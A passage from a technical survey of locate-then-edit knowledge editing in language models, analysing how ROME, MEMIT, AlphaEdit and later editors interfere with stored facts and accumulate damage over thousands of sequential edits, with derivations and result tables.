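so the deviation is the part of the change that fails to arrive at the other wording, or that overshoots it. With the identity matrix, p depends on the raw overlap, which for the three kinds of prompt in Qwen ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 in cosine. If the keys are equally long, about a tenth of the change goes missing. A deviation half as large again, as with C, would then correspond to about 15 per cent, provided that both edits deliver the same change on the original prompt. On this rough estimate, C makes the edit somewhat narrower, but no dramatic magnification is needed to explain it. The wordings were not that similar to begin with: two equally long keys with a cosine of 0.9 differ by a vector 45 per cent as long as either key.

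Comparing D with the tolerance is also less conclusive than it seems. Random noise spreads over all 3,584 dimensions of this model's hidden state, and typically only a sixtieth of its length lies along any one direction. The missing part of an edit lies entirely along δ and points back towards the old value, so it probably does much more harm than noise of the same length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing C with the identity matrix lowered the deviation from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7, so removing C would not be enough even by this criterion.

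Their editor, RoSE, therefore makes a second change. It searches for the merged value using the average gradient over eight wordings of each fact, which increases the tolerance. With both changes, efficacy for instructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 86.7 per cent, compared with 75.5 for MEMIT-Merge, and generality was 63.8 per cent, compared with 52.8. Locality was 63.3 per cent, compared with 63.8 for MEMIT-Merge and 64.3 for the unedited model. Gains were similar in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Leaving out either change lowered both efficacy and generality, so the identity matrix contributes to the improvement.

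It is less clear that removing C is safe. No method in this comparison lost more than a point of locality relative to the unedited model, so the test could show little about what C protects. A typical batch edited only about four facts, and the locality prompts concerned unrelated subjects, such as Bavaria after an edit to Imo State. The raw keys of such subjects have cosines near zero anyway. When Liu and colleagues applied edits one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoSE's overall score dropped from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

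### What it costs to reach another wording

The results for Redundant Editing and RoSE seem to disagree, since one gained generality at a great cost in locality and the other at almost none. The minimum for batch edits derived earlier suggests why both are possible. (Guo's impossibility theorem does not help here, because its "generalisation" covers only the edited key.)

Suppose two wordings of a fact have keys with equal leverage and a whitened cosine of c, and both need the same change δ. Making the change arrive in full at both keys multiplies the total squared movement of the stored values by

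$$\frac{2}{1+c}$$

compared with an edit to one of them. Lengthening δ until enough of it reaches the second wording multiplies the total by $1/c^2$ instead. The table works this out for c = 0.5 and a neighbouring subject that has a coefficient of 0.1 from each wording.

| Edit | Change at first wording | Change at second wording | Change at neighbour | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
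| One key | δ | 0.5δ | 0.1δ | 1 |
| One key, change twice as long | 2δ | δ | 0.2δ | 4 |
| Both keys | δ | δ | 0.13δ | 1.33 |

Fitting both keys reaches the second wording with much less disturbance to the neighbour than the alternative. It moves the neighbour's value a third more than the plain edit does, but moves the second wording's value twice as much. Redundant Editing resembles the middle row, with a change several times as long.

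ROME already does something close to what the last row describes when it averages the key over random openings. The coefficient is linear in the key that receives the edit, so its average over those openings is exactly 1. An editor could include questions and instructions in the same average. The guarantee does not cover wordings outside the average, so ROME can fail even on the plain prompt.

An edit that also covers a second wording thus needs a larger change the further apart the two wordings are. At c = 0.8 the factor is 1.11. For Urdu in Llama, with a coefficient of 0.015, it would be about 1.97, so covering the translation adds almost as much change as a separate edit, and more if the translated answer needs a different value.

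Changing the matrix in the middle of the formula can also change the balance between paraphrases and neighbours, if it affects them differently. Park and colleagues' measurements suggest that it could, because the part of the key shared by all names contributed far more to the shift at neighbouring subjects than at paraphrases. AlphaEdit's stricter limits on the weight change work on the same principle, but whether they help depends on the neighbours' own keys.

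No choice of matrix can keep an edit that changes the output equally for two wordings from reaching a neighbour whose key lies between theirs. Suppose the key of "iPhone 11" were a weighted average of the keys of "iPhone 16" in a statement and in a question. Any weight change that added δ to both "iPhone 16" outputs would also add δ to the output for "iPhone 11".

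## How interference adds up over many edits

A single unwanted shift of a hundredth of δ rarely changes an answer. But a model that someone keeps up to date receives hundreds or thousands of edits, and each one moves the values of all keys that overlap with its own. For ROME, the total follows from the single-edit coefficient. Let $\delta_i$ be the gap that the i-th edit closes, measured on the matrix as it stands after the edits before it. Hu and colleagues add up the n weight changes and get, for a key $k_j$ that no edit targets,

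$$W_n k_j - W_0 k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(e_i,j)\,\delta_i$$

For the key of an edited fact, the sum is shorter. Edit j closes whatever gap the earlier edits have left at its key, so only later edits push the value away from its target:

$$W_n k_{e_j} - v_{e_j} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} p(e_i,e_j)\,\delta_i$$

The most recent edit has no error, and the first edit collects n − 1 terms. Early edits therefore tend to suffer most.

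Both equations are exact if all edits use ROME on the same layer with the same C. When an editor changes several layers, edits in the lower layers also alter the keys in the higher ones, so the sums are only approximate.

### Linear or square-root growth

Hu and colleagues write that without orthogonal keys the interference "will accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". The number of terms does grow linearly, but the length of their sum depends on where they point. With $p_i$ for the coefficient of the i-th edit, the squared length is

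$$\Big|\sum_i p_i\delta_i\Big|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,|\delta_i|^2 + \sum_{i\neq l} p_i\,p_l\;\delta_i^T\delta_l$$

The first sum on the right has n positive terms, and the second has n(n − 1) terms that can be positive or negative. If the coefficients have random signs, or if the value changes are at right angles to each other, the second sum averages zero and the total shift grows as √n. If all the shifts point the same way, the second sum dominates and the total shift grows in proportion to n.

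The table gives estimates for both cases. They assume that all edits have the same length |δ| and that every coefficient has the typical size $1/\sqrt m$, with m = 14,336 as in Llama-3-8B.

| Number of edits | Shift if the terms are independent | Shift if they are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 \|δ\| | 0.08 \|δ\| |
| 100 | 0.08 \|δ\| | 0.8 \|δ\| |
| 1,000 | 0.26 \|δ\| | 8 \|δ\| |
| 10,000 | 0.8 \|δ\| | 84 \|δ\| |

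After 1,000 edits the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 32. Real edits probably lie in between, because even a small common component eventually takes over. Suppose that the coefficients average μ instead of zero, and that the value changes have an average $\bar\delta$. If the two vary independently, the mean squared shift is about

$$\frac{n}{m}\,|\delta|^2 + n^2\mu^2\,|\bar\delta|^2$$

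With invented values of μ = 0.002 and a $\bar\delta$ 0.3 times as long as a typical δ, the second part becomes larger than the first after about 190 edits. The average coefficient is plausibly above zero, because the keys of different names seem to share a component. The value changes could share one too, for example if many edits insert the same answer.

So linear growth is possible, but it doesn't follow that the shift tends to infinity. The gap $\delta_i$ in Hu and colleagues' formula already contains what earlier edits have done. Suppose every pair of keys has the coefficient μ and every edit aims at a fixed target, a distance $\bar\delta$ from the original output and always in the same direction. The first edit moves all other keys' values by $\mu\bar\delta$, so the second has only $(1-\mu)\bar\delta$ left to close. After n edits, the shift at an unedited key is

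$$\big(1-(1-\mu)^n\big)\,\bar\delta$$

For μ = 0.01 this is 63 per cent of $\bar\delta$ after 100 edits, and it never exceeds $\bar\delta$, whereas adding up equal terms would give ten times $\bar\delta$ after 1,000 edits. This limit depends on fixed targets. In practice, ROME and MEMIT search for each new value using the already edited model, and nothing guarantees that the search will produce a smaller change when earlier edits have moved the output.

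A single later edit with a coefficient of 0.5 does more damage to an earlier one than 1,000 independent edits of typical size. If ten of the 20,391 subjects in CounterFact overlapped this strongly with a given subject, 1,000 random edits would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The damage to some facts would therefore come in jumps, when a strongly overlapping subject is edited.

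### The experiment with GPT-J

To show that interference leads to forgetting, Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME and recorded the model's confidence in the right answers to a separate set of test facts. Its confidence fell as the edits continued, and they stopped when the model had forgotten the test facts.

This confirms that repeated ROME edits damage unrelated knowledge, but it can't show how interference grows. A probability is a nonlinear function of the layer's output, so it can stay high while the output drifts steadily, then drop quickly once a wrong answer becomes nearly as likely. Hu and colleagues also don't compare the decline with the sum they derived. One could compute $\sum_i p(e_i,j)\,\delta_i$ for each test fact and check whether the facts with the largest sums are lost first.

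In the MEMIT paper's tests, ROME began to degrade GPT-J at 32 edits. With 16,384 dimensions and coefficients of typical size, 32 independent edits would move another value by only about 4 per cent of |δ|, and 32 perfectly aligned ones by 25 per cent. This gives some reason to doubt that overlaps of typical size explain the degradation. Larger overlaps between names could account for some of the difference, as could the mismatched keys in ROME's first public code.

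### Wrongly activated keys and overlapping value changes

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, measured the accumulated shift directly. They write the weight change of each edit as a column times a row, $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^T$. The column $\alpha_i$ is the requested change in value, and the inner product $\beta_i^Tk$ determines how much of it reaches a key k. (For an exact ROME edit this product is the interference coefficient.) They define the "superimposed noise" at the key of edit e as

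$$\Big|\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big|^2 - |\Delta_e k_e|^2 \;=\! \sum_{(i,l)\neq(e,e)} (\beta_i^Tk_e)\,(\alpha_i^T\alpha_l)\,(\beta_l^Tk_e)$$

In each term, the products $\beta_i^Tk_e$ are large when the key of one fact activates the edit of another, and $\alpha_i^T\alpha_l$ is large when two edits change their values in similar directions. The same expansion separates linear from square-root growth.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, Cao and colleagues found that as the number of CounterFact edits grew, the average noise rose and efficacy fell, dropping sharply once the noise passed a certain level. They also tested AlphaEdit, which restricts the directions of its edits and keeps a record of the keys it has edited. In GPT-2 XL, its average $\beta_i^Tk_e$ over unrelated pairs was much smaller than MEMIT's. Because this average keeps the signs, it corresponds to μ, which drives linear growth in the estimate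 above.

The noise measure has two weaknesses. If later edits cancel an edit completely, its noise is negative even though the edit is lost. The measure also includes shifts from edits made before edit e, which the search for $\alpha_e$ already accounted for.

Their method, DeltaEdit, leaves the rows $\beta_i$ as AlphaEdit computes them and restricts the columns. Before each edit, it calculates how far the earlier edits have moved the output at the new key. If this exceeds a threshold, which follows a running average, DeltaEdit confines the search for $\alpha_e$ to directions orthogonal to the earlier changes. A value in GPT-2 XL has only 1,600 dimensions, so the changes from 3,000 edits could span all of them. DeltaEdit therefore blocks only the strongest directions of earlier change, up to three quarters of the dimensions.

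The table shows percentage scores after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The scoring is stricter than usual because an answer counts only if its token is the most probable of all tokens.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 25.7 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
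| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 77.1 | 53.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | DeltaEdit | 93.9 | 56.5 | 34.2 |

The strict scores matter here because the usual comparison of two words understates the damage. Under that comparison, the Llama model that MEMIT had ruined still scored 50 per cent on efficacy, which is chance level, and 82 per cent on locality, well above AlphaEdit's 64 per cent.

On zsRE, DeltaEdit was hardly better than AlphaEdit (94.9 against 94.5 per cent efficacy in Llama-3-8B). Cao and colleagues suggest that the answers in zsRE are less similar to each other, so the value changes overlap less to begin with. This explanation fits the formula, and comparing the products $\alpha_i^T\alpha_l$ in the two datasets would test it. The results for GPT-2 XL fit less well. DeltaEdit reduced the noise there only modestly but clearly improved efficacy, so efficacy apparently depends on more than the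 total length of the shift.

Orthogonal value changes can't eliminate interference, because even when every $\alpha_i^T\alpha_l$ with i ≠ l is zero, the terms with i = l remain, and they are never negative. At best, DeltaEdit reduces the growth from linear to square-root. To slow it further, an editor has to reduce the coefficients.

### Remembering earlier edits

MEMIT uses the same C for every edit in a sequence, so a key gets no more protection after its edit than before. An editor can change this by adding each edited key to C, so that the key is protected during later edits like the rest of the stored knowledge.

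In the earlier example with three keys in a plane, suppose an editor has changed $k_1$ and now edits $k_2$ exactly. The table shows what fraction of the second change reaches the other two keys, depending on how much extra weight $k_1$ gets in C.

| Extra weight on $k_1$ | Effect on $k_1$ (already edited) | Effect on $k_3$ (never edited) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.19 |

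The memory protects the first edit but moves part of the interference to the unedited key. This is hard to avoid in two dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, the interference can spread over many keys, with only a small shift at each.

For MEMIT, the amount of protection has a simple form. If the key of edit j has leverage $h_j$, adding it once to the stored term reduces the inner product that carries later edits to it by the factor

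$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+h_j}$$

With the usual λ of 15,000 and a leverage of 15,000, this halves the interference. When leverage is high relative to λ, more of the edit also takes effect initially, so the edits that take effect most fully are also the best protected from interference.

### A series of edits that equals one batch

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, go one step further and ask for a sequential update that gives exactly the same matrix as a batch edit of all facts so far. (This is not the Liu of the "covariance trap" paper.) Let $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ be the change that fact i needs relative to the original matrix, and let

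$$A_j = \lambda C + \sum_{i\le j} k_ik_i^T, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i\le j} r_ik_i^T$$

MEMIT's batch solution for the first j facts is then $W_j = W_0 + B_jA_j^{-1}$. When a new pair (k, v) arrives, the solution for j + 1 facts is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v - W_jk)\,k^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

Liu and colleagues prove this with the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula, but there is a shorter way. Replace $B_j$ with $(W_j-W_0)A_j$ and $A_j$ with $A_{j+1}-kk^T$. This gives

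$$B_{j+1} = (W_j-W_0)\,A_{j+1} + (v-W_jk)\,k^T$$

and multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ completes the proof. Statisticians and engineers have long used the same update under the name recursive least squares.

The editor needs to keep only the matrix A and the original weights, not a list of past facts. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, A takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, however many edits it summarises. Since a batch solution doesn't depend on the order of its facts, early edits are no longer at a disadvantage.

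The update differs from plain sequential MEMIT in two ways, which Liu and colleagues use to classify existing editors:

| Type of editor | Keys in the inverted matrix | Change it applies | Bound on growth of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic (MEMIT) | stored keys and the current one | $r$ | linear |
| History-regularised (AlphaEdit) | also all earlier edited keys | $r$ | logarithmic |
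| Batch-equivalent | also all earlier edited keys | $r$ minus what earlier edits already deliver | constant |

The second difference depends on how the editor defines its target. A history-regularised editor that kept the targets fixed and measured each gap from the current output would already be batch-equivalent. The two types differ here because existing editors run a new search on the edited model and add the full result. In a test on Llama-3, Liu and colleagues subtracted only half of what earlier edits had contributed, and the results fell between those of the two types.

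Fixed targets would help even an editor without a memory. Repeated passes of exact ROME edits over the same list of facts would approach the exact batch solution, provided the keys are linearly independent. This is Kaczmarz's method for solving linear equations, published in 1937. In a single pass, however, later edits still disturb earlier ones.

### How far the bounds explain the collapse

The bounds in the last column concern the Frobenius norm of the weights. They rest on two assumptions. No key is longer than a constant $k_{max}$ and no requested change is longer than $r_{max}$, and the average of $kk^T$ has no eigenvalue below a positive number a, for edited keys as well as for stored ones. With s as the smallest eigenvalue of the stored keys' matrix, the weights grow beyond their original norm by at most

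$$\frac{r_{max}}{2\sqrt s}\,t, \qquad \frac{r_{max}k_{max}}{a}\,(1+\log t), \qquad \frac{r_{max}k_{max}}{a}$$

after t edits by the history-agnostic, history-regularised and batch-equivalent editors.

The logarithmic and constant bounds do not cover most of the experiments. Their proof needs the edited keys alone to reach every direction of the key space, which takes at least as many edits as a key has dimensions. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 and GPT-J 16,384, but the experiments stop at 10,000 edits. Until then, the smallest eigenvalue for the edited keys is zero, and a cannot be positive. Using only the stored keys to keep the inverse under control, one can still show that the batch solution changes the weights by at most

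$$\frac{r_{max}}{2\sqrt s}\,\sqrt t$$

This is much better than linear growth, but the norm still increases. The norms that Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B are closer to this pattern. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the batch-equivalent editor increased the norm from 170 to 212 in the first edited layer and by 4 to 12 per cent in the other four. In the first layer, the square of the norm rises at a slowly falling rate, so if the change is roughly at right angles to the original weights, its length grows a little more slowly than √t.

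The linear bound has a different limitation, because Liu and colleagues show that history-agnostic editing can reach it using an example with no fixed target. In this one-dimensional example, every edit has the same key and requests the same further change, even though earlier edits have already moved the output. With a fixed target, the gap would halve at each step and the weights would settle. The example shows what can happen when an editor doesn't account for the effect of its earlier edits.

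They also note that near a collapse the keys and requested changes may grow along with the weights. The constants $r_{max}$ and $k_{max}$ then no longer hold, so the bounds describe only the slow drift before a collapse. Whether larger weights harm the model even without interference between keys is a separate question.

### Results after 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, 10,000 times in a row. After about 2,000 edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Llama-3 no longer gave the new answers and had lost much of its ability to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. A batch edit of 10,000 facts still worked.

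This result is worse for AlphaEdit than Cao and colleagues' 77 per cent after 3,000 edits. The two tests use different versions of Llama-3-8B and may also differ in the number of facts per step. Fewer facts per step mean more steps, and therefore more chances for one edit to disturb another.

The next table compares the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT with three other editors on CounterFact facts in Llama-3. PMET is a refinement of MEMIT without a memory. SimIE adjusts another editor's updates to protect earlier edits, but uses the identity matrix in place of C. HSE accounts for previously edited keys when searching for the new value. An answer again counts as correct only if it is the most probable token.

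| Editor | Efficacy, 300 edits | Efficacy, 6,000 edits | Locality, 300 edits | Locality, 6,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 79.7 | 0 | 20.4 | 0 |
| SimIE | 98.8 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| HSE | 99.3 | 64.6 | 20.9 | 4.1 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 99.3 | 96.4 | 21.0 | 21.5 |

After 300 edits, all four have almost the same locality, and a short test would not have distinguished the last three. The locality scores are low because the measure is strict, and they don't indicate damage. SERAC, an editor that doesn't change the model's weights and failed to make any of its edits in a related test, scored 21.6. The unedited model would probably score about the same.

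Keeping a memory of earlier keys helps even without the full batch-equivalent update. History-agnostic editors typically degraded after a few hundred edits, and history-regularised ones after several thousand. In one case, MEMIT with a memory of earlier keys lasted until about 6,000 edits before its weights suddenly grew and its performance fell. When Liu and colleagues combined a history-agnostic AlphaEdit with methods that shrink or prune each weight change after computing it, the editor lasted only a few hundred edits longer. Like a larger λ, these methods weaken the intended effect of an edit along with the interference.

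Sequential edits equal a batch edit only in exact arithmetic. After 10,000 CounterFact edits of Qwen3-8B at ordinary 32-bit precision, a batch edit had an efficacy of 91.3 per cent. Updating both the inverse of A and the weights step by step gave only 81.2 per cent, because rounding errors built up. Recomputing the inverse each time gave 88.2 per cent, and recomputing the whole change from A, B and the original weights gave 91.3 again. The paper's claim of speed, 9 hours for 10,000 edits of Llama-3-8B compared with 16 for MEMIT, is based on the step-by-step version, so it does not apply to the version that matched the batch edit.

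The guarantee also requires the keys and targets to stay fixed. They do not when MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, because each layer's change alters the input of the next. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by treating the layers as independent. With MEMIT's original scheme, Qwen3-8B reached 89.7 per cent efficacy with target values from the original model and 93.8 per cent with values from the edited one, compared with 92.1 per cent for a batch edit. A small departure from the exact batch solution therefore does little harm.

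### What joint solving does to the limit

A batch edit and a series of single edits start from the same model, the same facts and the same C. In the lowest edited layer, the keys also stay identical, since no edit changes anything below it. Yet in Llama-3 the series fails after about 2,000 facts, while the batch edit still works at 10,000. So the overlap between keys does not alone determine how many edits a model can take. Hu and colleagues' sum describes what happens when each edit is computed without accounting for earlier ones. An editor that solves for all the edits together can choose weight changes whose side effects cancel at the edited keys.

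The comparison is imperfect because a sequential editor works on a model that earlier edits have already altered. It takes its keys in the higher edited layers from that model and searches for new values on it too. These worse inputs may explain some of the difference, but target values from the edited model gave good results, which suggests that the search, at least, is not the main problem.

Overlapping keys still cause interference when the edits are solved jointly. In Qwen3-8B, the efficacy of the batch-equivalent editor fell from 98.8 per cent after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 91.3 after 10,000, and locality fell from 11.3 to 8.8. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5 to 70.5. With more facts in the batch, the least-squares solution has to fit more facts with the same number of dimensions, so it fits each one a little less closely.

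## Confining edits to directions that stored keys do not use

Solving edits jointly protects the facts that an editor has already changed, but the keys of all other stored facts still overlap with the edited ones. An editor can protect those facts more directly by forbidding weight changes along any direction that stored keys use. If every row of the weight change is at right angles to every stored key, no stored value changes, however many edits follow. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds an editor on this idea, and several later editors extend it.

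### The projection in AlphaEdit

Let $K_0$ contain the stored keys as columns, in practice 100,000 keys from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit aims for a weight change Δ with $\Delta K_0 = 0$, which requires its rows to lie in the null space, the set of directions orthogonal to all stored keys. Fang and colleagues compute this space from the much smaller matrix $K_0K_0^T$, which has the same null space and equals the key covariance C up to scale. They split it into eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

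$$K_0K_0^T = U\Sigma U^T$$

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the stored keys use the direction of its eigenvector, and zero means that no key uses it. Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. With the eigenvectors of these directions as the columns of $\hat U$, the projector is

$$P = \hat U\hat U^T$$

Multiplying a key by P deletes its components along the used directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The editor then looks for the best weight change of the form ΔP. It no longer needs a term for stored keys, because the projection is supposed to protect them. With $K_1$ for the new keys, $K_p$ for the keys of past edits and R for the requested changes, the solution is

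$$\Delta_{Alpha} = R\,K_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + \rho I)^{-1}$$

The number ρ penalises the size of the weight change and is 1 in the original formula.

For a single new key and no past edits, the formula reduces to a form like the earlier ones. The value of another key $k_j$ moves by

$$\frac{k_e^TPk_j}{\rho + k_e^TPk_e}\;\delta$$

AlphaEdit replaces $C^{-1}$ with P. $C^{-1}$ divides the component along each eigenvector of $C$ by its eigenvalue, while P multiplies that component by 0 or 1. AlphaEdit's projection is therefore a coarser version of the protection that ROME and MEMIT already had.

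### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts, 100 at a time, and scored them with the usual comparison of two answers. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Locality before editing | Locality, MEMIT | Locality, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 | 98.9 | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
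| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit's reported average gain over existing methods was 36.7 per cent. On six general language tests, Llama-3 kept its original scores through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while its scores approached zero after 2,000 edits with the other editors. In a reproducibility study from June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the efficacy, generality and locality scores for all three models.

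However, the locality scores do not fit the theory well. Locality in Llama-3 fell by more than 20 points from 89.5 per cent, but it would have stayed at that level if no stored value had changed.

### Why the exact null space is empty

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^T$ typically has full rank, so the stored keys use every direction at least a little. The null space then contains only the zero vector. If the guarantee $\Delta K_0 = 0$ held exactly, multiplying by $K_0^T(K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$ would give $\Delta = 0$, and the editor could not change anything. Any AlphaEdit edit that works must therefore break the guarantee to some extent. ROME, by contrast, needs full rank to invert $C$.

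AlphaEdit avoids the problem through its threshold, but the threshold is an absolute number, so its effect depends on the scale of the keys. In a gated MLP, multiplying $W_{up}$ by 10 and dividing the edited matrix by 10 leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes all eigenvalues 100 times as large. The same threshold would then remove more directions from the edit.

Liu and colleagues measured the resulting leakage, which they define as

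$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|$$

Leakage is the square root of the total squared movement of the stored values. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing across 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, with or without the term for past edits, and was often larger than MEMIT's.

The paper presents this as a contradiction of what null-space editing promises. It is one, but it is less surprising because an edit based on $C^{-1}$ moves the stored values as little as possible. A projector treats all directions below the threshold alike, while $C^{-1}$ gives a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 ninety times the weight of one with 0.009. For the same change at the edited key, AlphaEdit therefore moves the stored values at least as much as the covariance-based formula does.

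### Full rank with few strong directions

A matrix can have full rank even if most of its directions hardly matter. Suppose, for illustration, that keys with 14,336 dimensions, as in Llama-3-8B, have a mean square of 1 along each of 40 directions and 0.001 along each of the remaining 14,296. No eigenvalue is zero, so there is no null space. But the 40 strong directions account for 74 per cent of the keys' squared length, and a threshold of 0.01 separates them from the rest.

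The real spectrum has a similar shape. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions in an edited layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceed AlphaEdit's default threshold. The projector is close to the identity matrix, with diagonal entries near 1 and negligible entries elsewhere. It looks similar in the other layers and models they edited. They conclude that the projection leaves most edits largely unchanged.

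That doesn't follow from the appearance of the matrix, because the projector's effect depends on how much of the keys it deletes, which a picture of P does not show. In the invented example, the diagonal entries of P average 0.997, so P also looks like the identity matrix, but it deletes about three quarters of a typical key's squared length. If keys are otherwise random, the typical interference coefficient for an exact edit is about 0.12 with the identity matrix and 0.008 with either P or $C^{-1}$. Removing 40 of 14,336 directions therefore reduces interference nearly as much as whitening would.

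Edited keys usually share the strong directions with stored keys, and the effect of removing those directions varies between pairs of keys. Suppose all keys have equal length and the strong directions contain three quarters of each key's squared length. The next table uses invented cosines between the strong parts and between the weak parts of three pairs of keys, and gives the coefficient of an exact edit with and without the projector.

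| Other key | Cosine of strong parts | Cosine of weak parts | Coefficient without P | Coefficient with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated subject | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A closely related subject | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same subject in a paraphrase | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The projector removes interference with subjects that resemble the edited one only in what most keys have in common. It increases interference with subjects that resemble it in the weak directions, because the edit must now make the whole change through those directions. If a prompt's wording mainly affects the weak part of the key, projection also makes the edit generalize less well to other wordings.

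The default threshold may also miss the directions that names share. Park and colleagues found that most of AlphaEdit's effect on neighbouring subjects passes through these directions.

### Switching the projector off

Yang and colleagues ran AlphaEdit without its projector on Llama-3-8B, with the same penalty ρ on the size of the weight change, and found that efficacy, generality and locality hardly changed over most of the range of ρ. They conclude that this penalty, rather than the projection, accounts for most of AlphaEdit's robustness.

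Other results in their paper suggest that the projector does help. They also tested a version of their own editor with neither a projector nor Fisher weights, only a uniform penalty with ρ = 0.001. Its objective is AlphaEdit's without P, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's CounterFact scores, in per cent, after about 1,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Editor | ρ | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
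|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.1 | 99.8 | 91.4 | 74.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.01 | 99.8 | 91.2 | 74.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 |
| Uniform penalty, no projector | 0.001 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

At ρ = 0.001, the projector improves locality by almost 3 points. Other differences between the two implementations could explain part of this gap, but it is much larger than the variation of 0.2 to 0.3 points that Yang and colleagues found between random seeds.

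The penalty prevents a collapse, but above the level needed for that, its strength matters little. In the first four rows, changing the penalty strength ρ by a factor of 1,000 moves no score by more than 2 points. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average of the three scores varied by about 1.6 points over the same range. The strength has a large effect only at much smaller values. At ρ = 0.00001, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude during the series and the edits failed. At 0.0001 there were large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards the changes stayed bounded.

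A short calculation shows how it prevents one. Whatever the keys, the formula satisfies

$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\|R\|}{2\sqrt\rho}$$

The weight change can be at most 0.5 times as large as the requested changes R when ρ = 1, about 16 times when ρ = 0.001, and about 158 times when ρ = 0.00001. Edits approach this limit when the keys in a batch are nearly parallel but need different values. Growth by many orders of magnitude also requires R to grow, which can happen because the search for each new value starts from a model that earlier edits have damaged.

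Neither the test without the projector nor the table measures leakage. A projector that removes the strongest directions could reduce leakage considerably without changing many answers to the test prompts, since a shift of a tenth of δ is often too small to change an answer. About 1,000 edits may also be too few to show the difference.

### Stronger projection

If the default projector removes too little, an editor can lower the threshold to remove more. When Yang and colleagues tried this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, locality improved steadily as the threshold fell, but efficacy and generality dropped sharply. They explain that the removed directions also contain information the edit needs.

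Part of this trade-off may come from keeping ρ fixed. The share of the requested change that arrives at a single edited key is

$$\frac{|Pk_e|^2}{\rho + |Pk_e|^2}$$

With ρ = 1, a key whose remaining part has a squared length of 9 receives 90 per cent of the change. If a stronger projection reduces that squared length to 0.25, the key receives only 20 per cent. Locality could then improve simply because the edit is weaker, as with a larger λ in MEMIT. Lowering ρ together with the threshold, and comparing editors at equal efficacy, would separate the effect of a weaker edit from that of a more selective one.

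But a lower ρ also has a drawback. The update can deliver all of δ through a small remaining part of the key only if its row vector has length $1/|Pk_e|$. If the remaining part is a tenth as long as the whole key, the row must be at least ten times as long as without the projector, which makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the weak directions. That sensitivity would reduce generality even where efficacy recovers.

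### Bringing the stored keys back

BetaEdit repairs the leakage by restoring the term that AlphaEdit removed. Its objective penalises movement of the stored values again, with a weight of λ, although P still restricts the edit. The solution for a batch is

$$\Delta_{Beta} = R\,K_1^TP\,\big(\rho I + (K_1K_1^T + \lambda K_0K_0^T)P\big)^{-1}$$

This formula is the same as MEMIT's when P is the identity matrix and ρ is zero. When edits are made in a series, BetaEdit also protects the keys of past edits. Every 1,000 edits, it recomputes P from the combined matrix of stored and edited keys, keeping only directions with eigenvalues below 0.02.

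Liu and colleagues compared the editors on CounterFact, editing one fact at a time. All the editors in the table take past edits into account, so MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ mainly in how they protect other knowledge. The scores are efficacy in per cent, and an answer counts only if it is the most probable one.

| Model | Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
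| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
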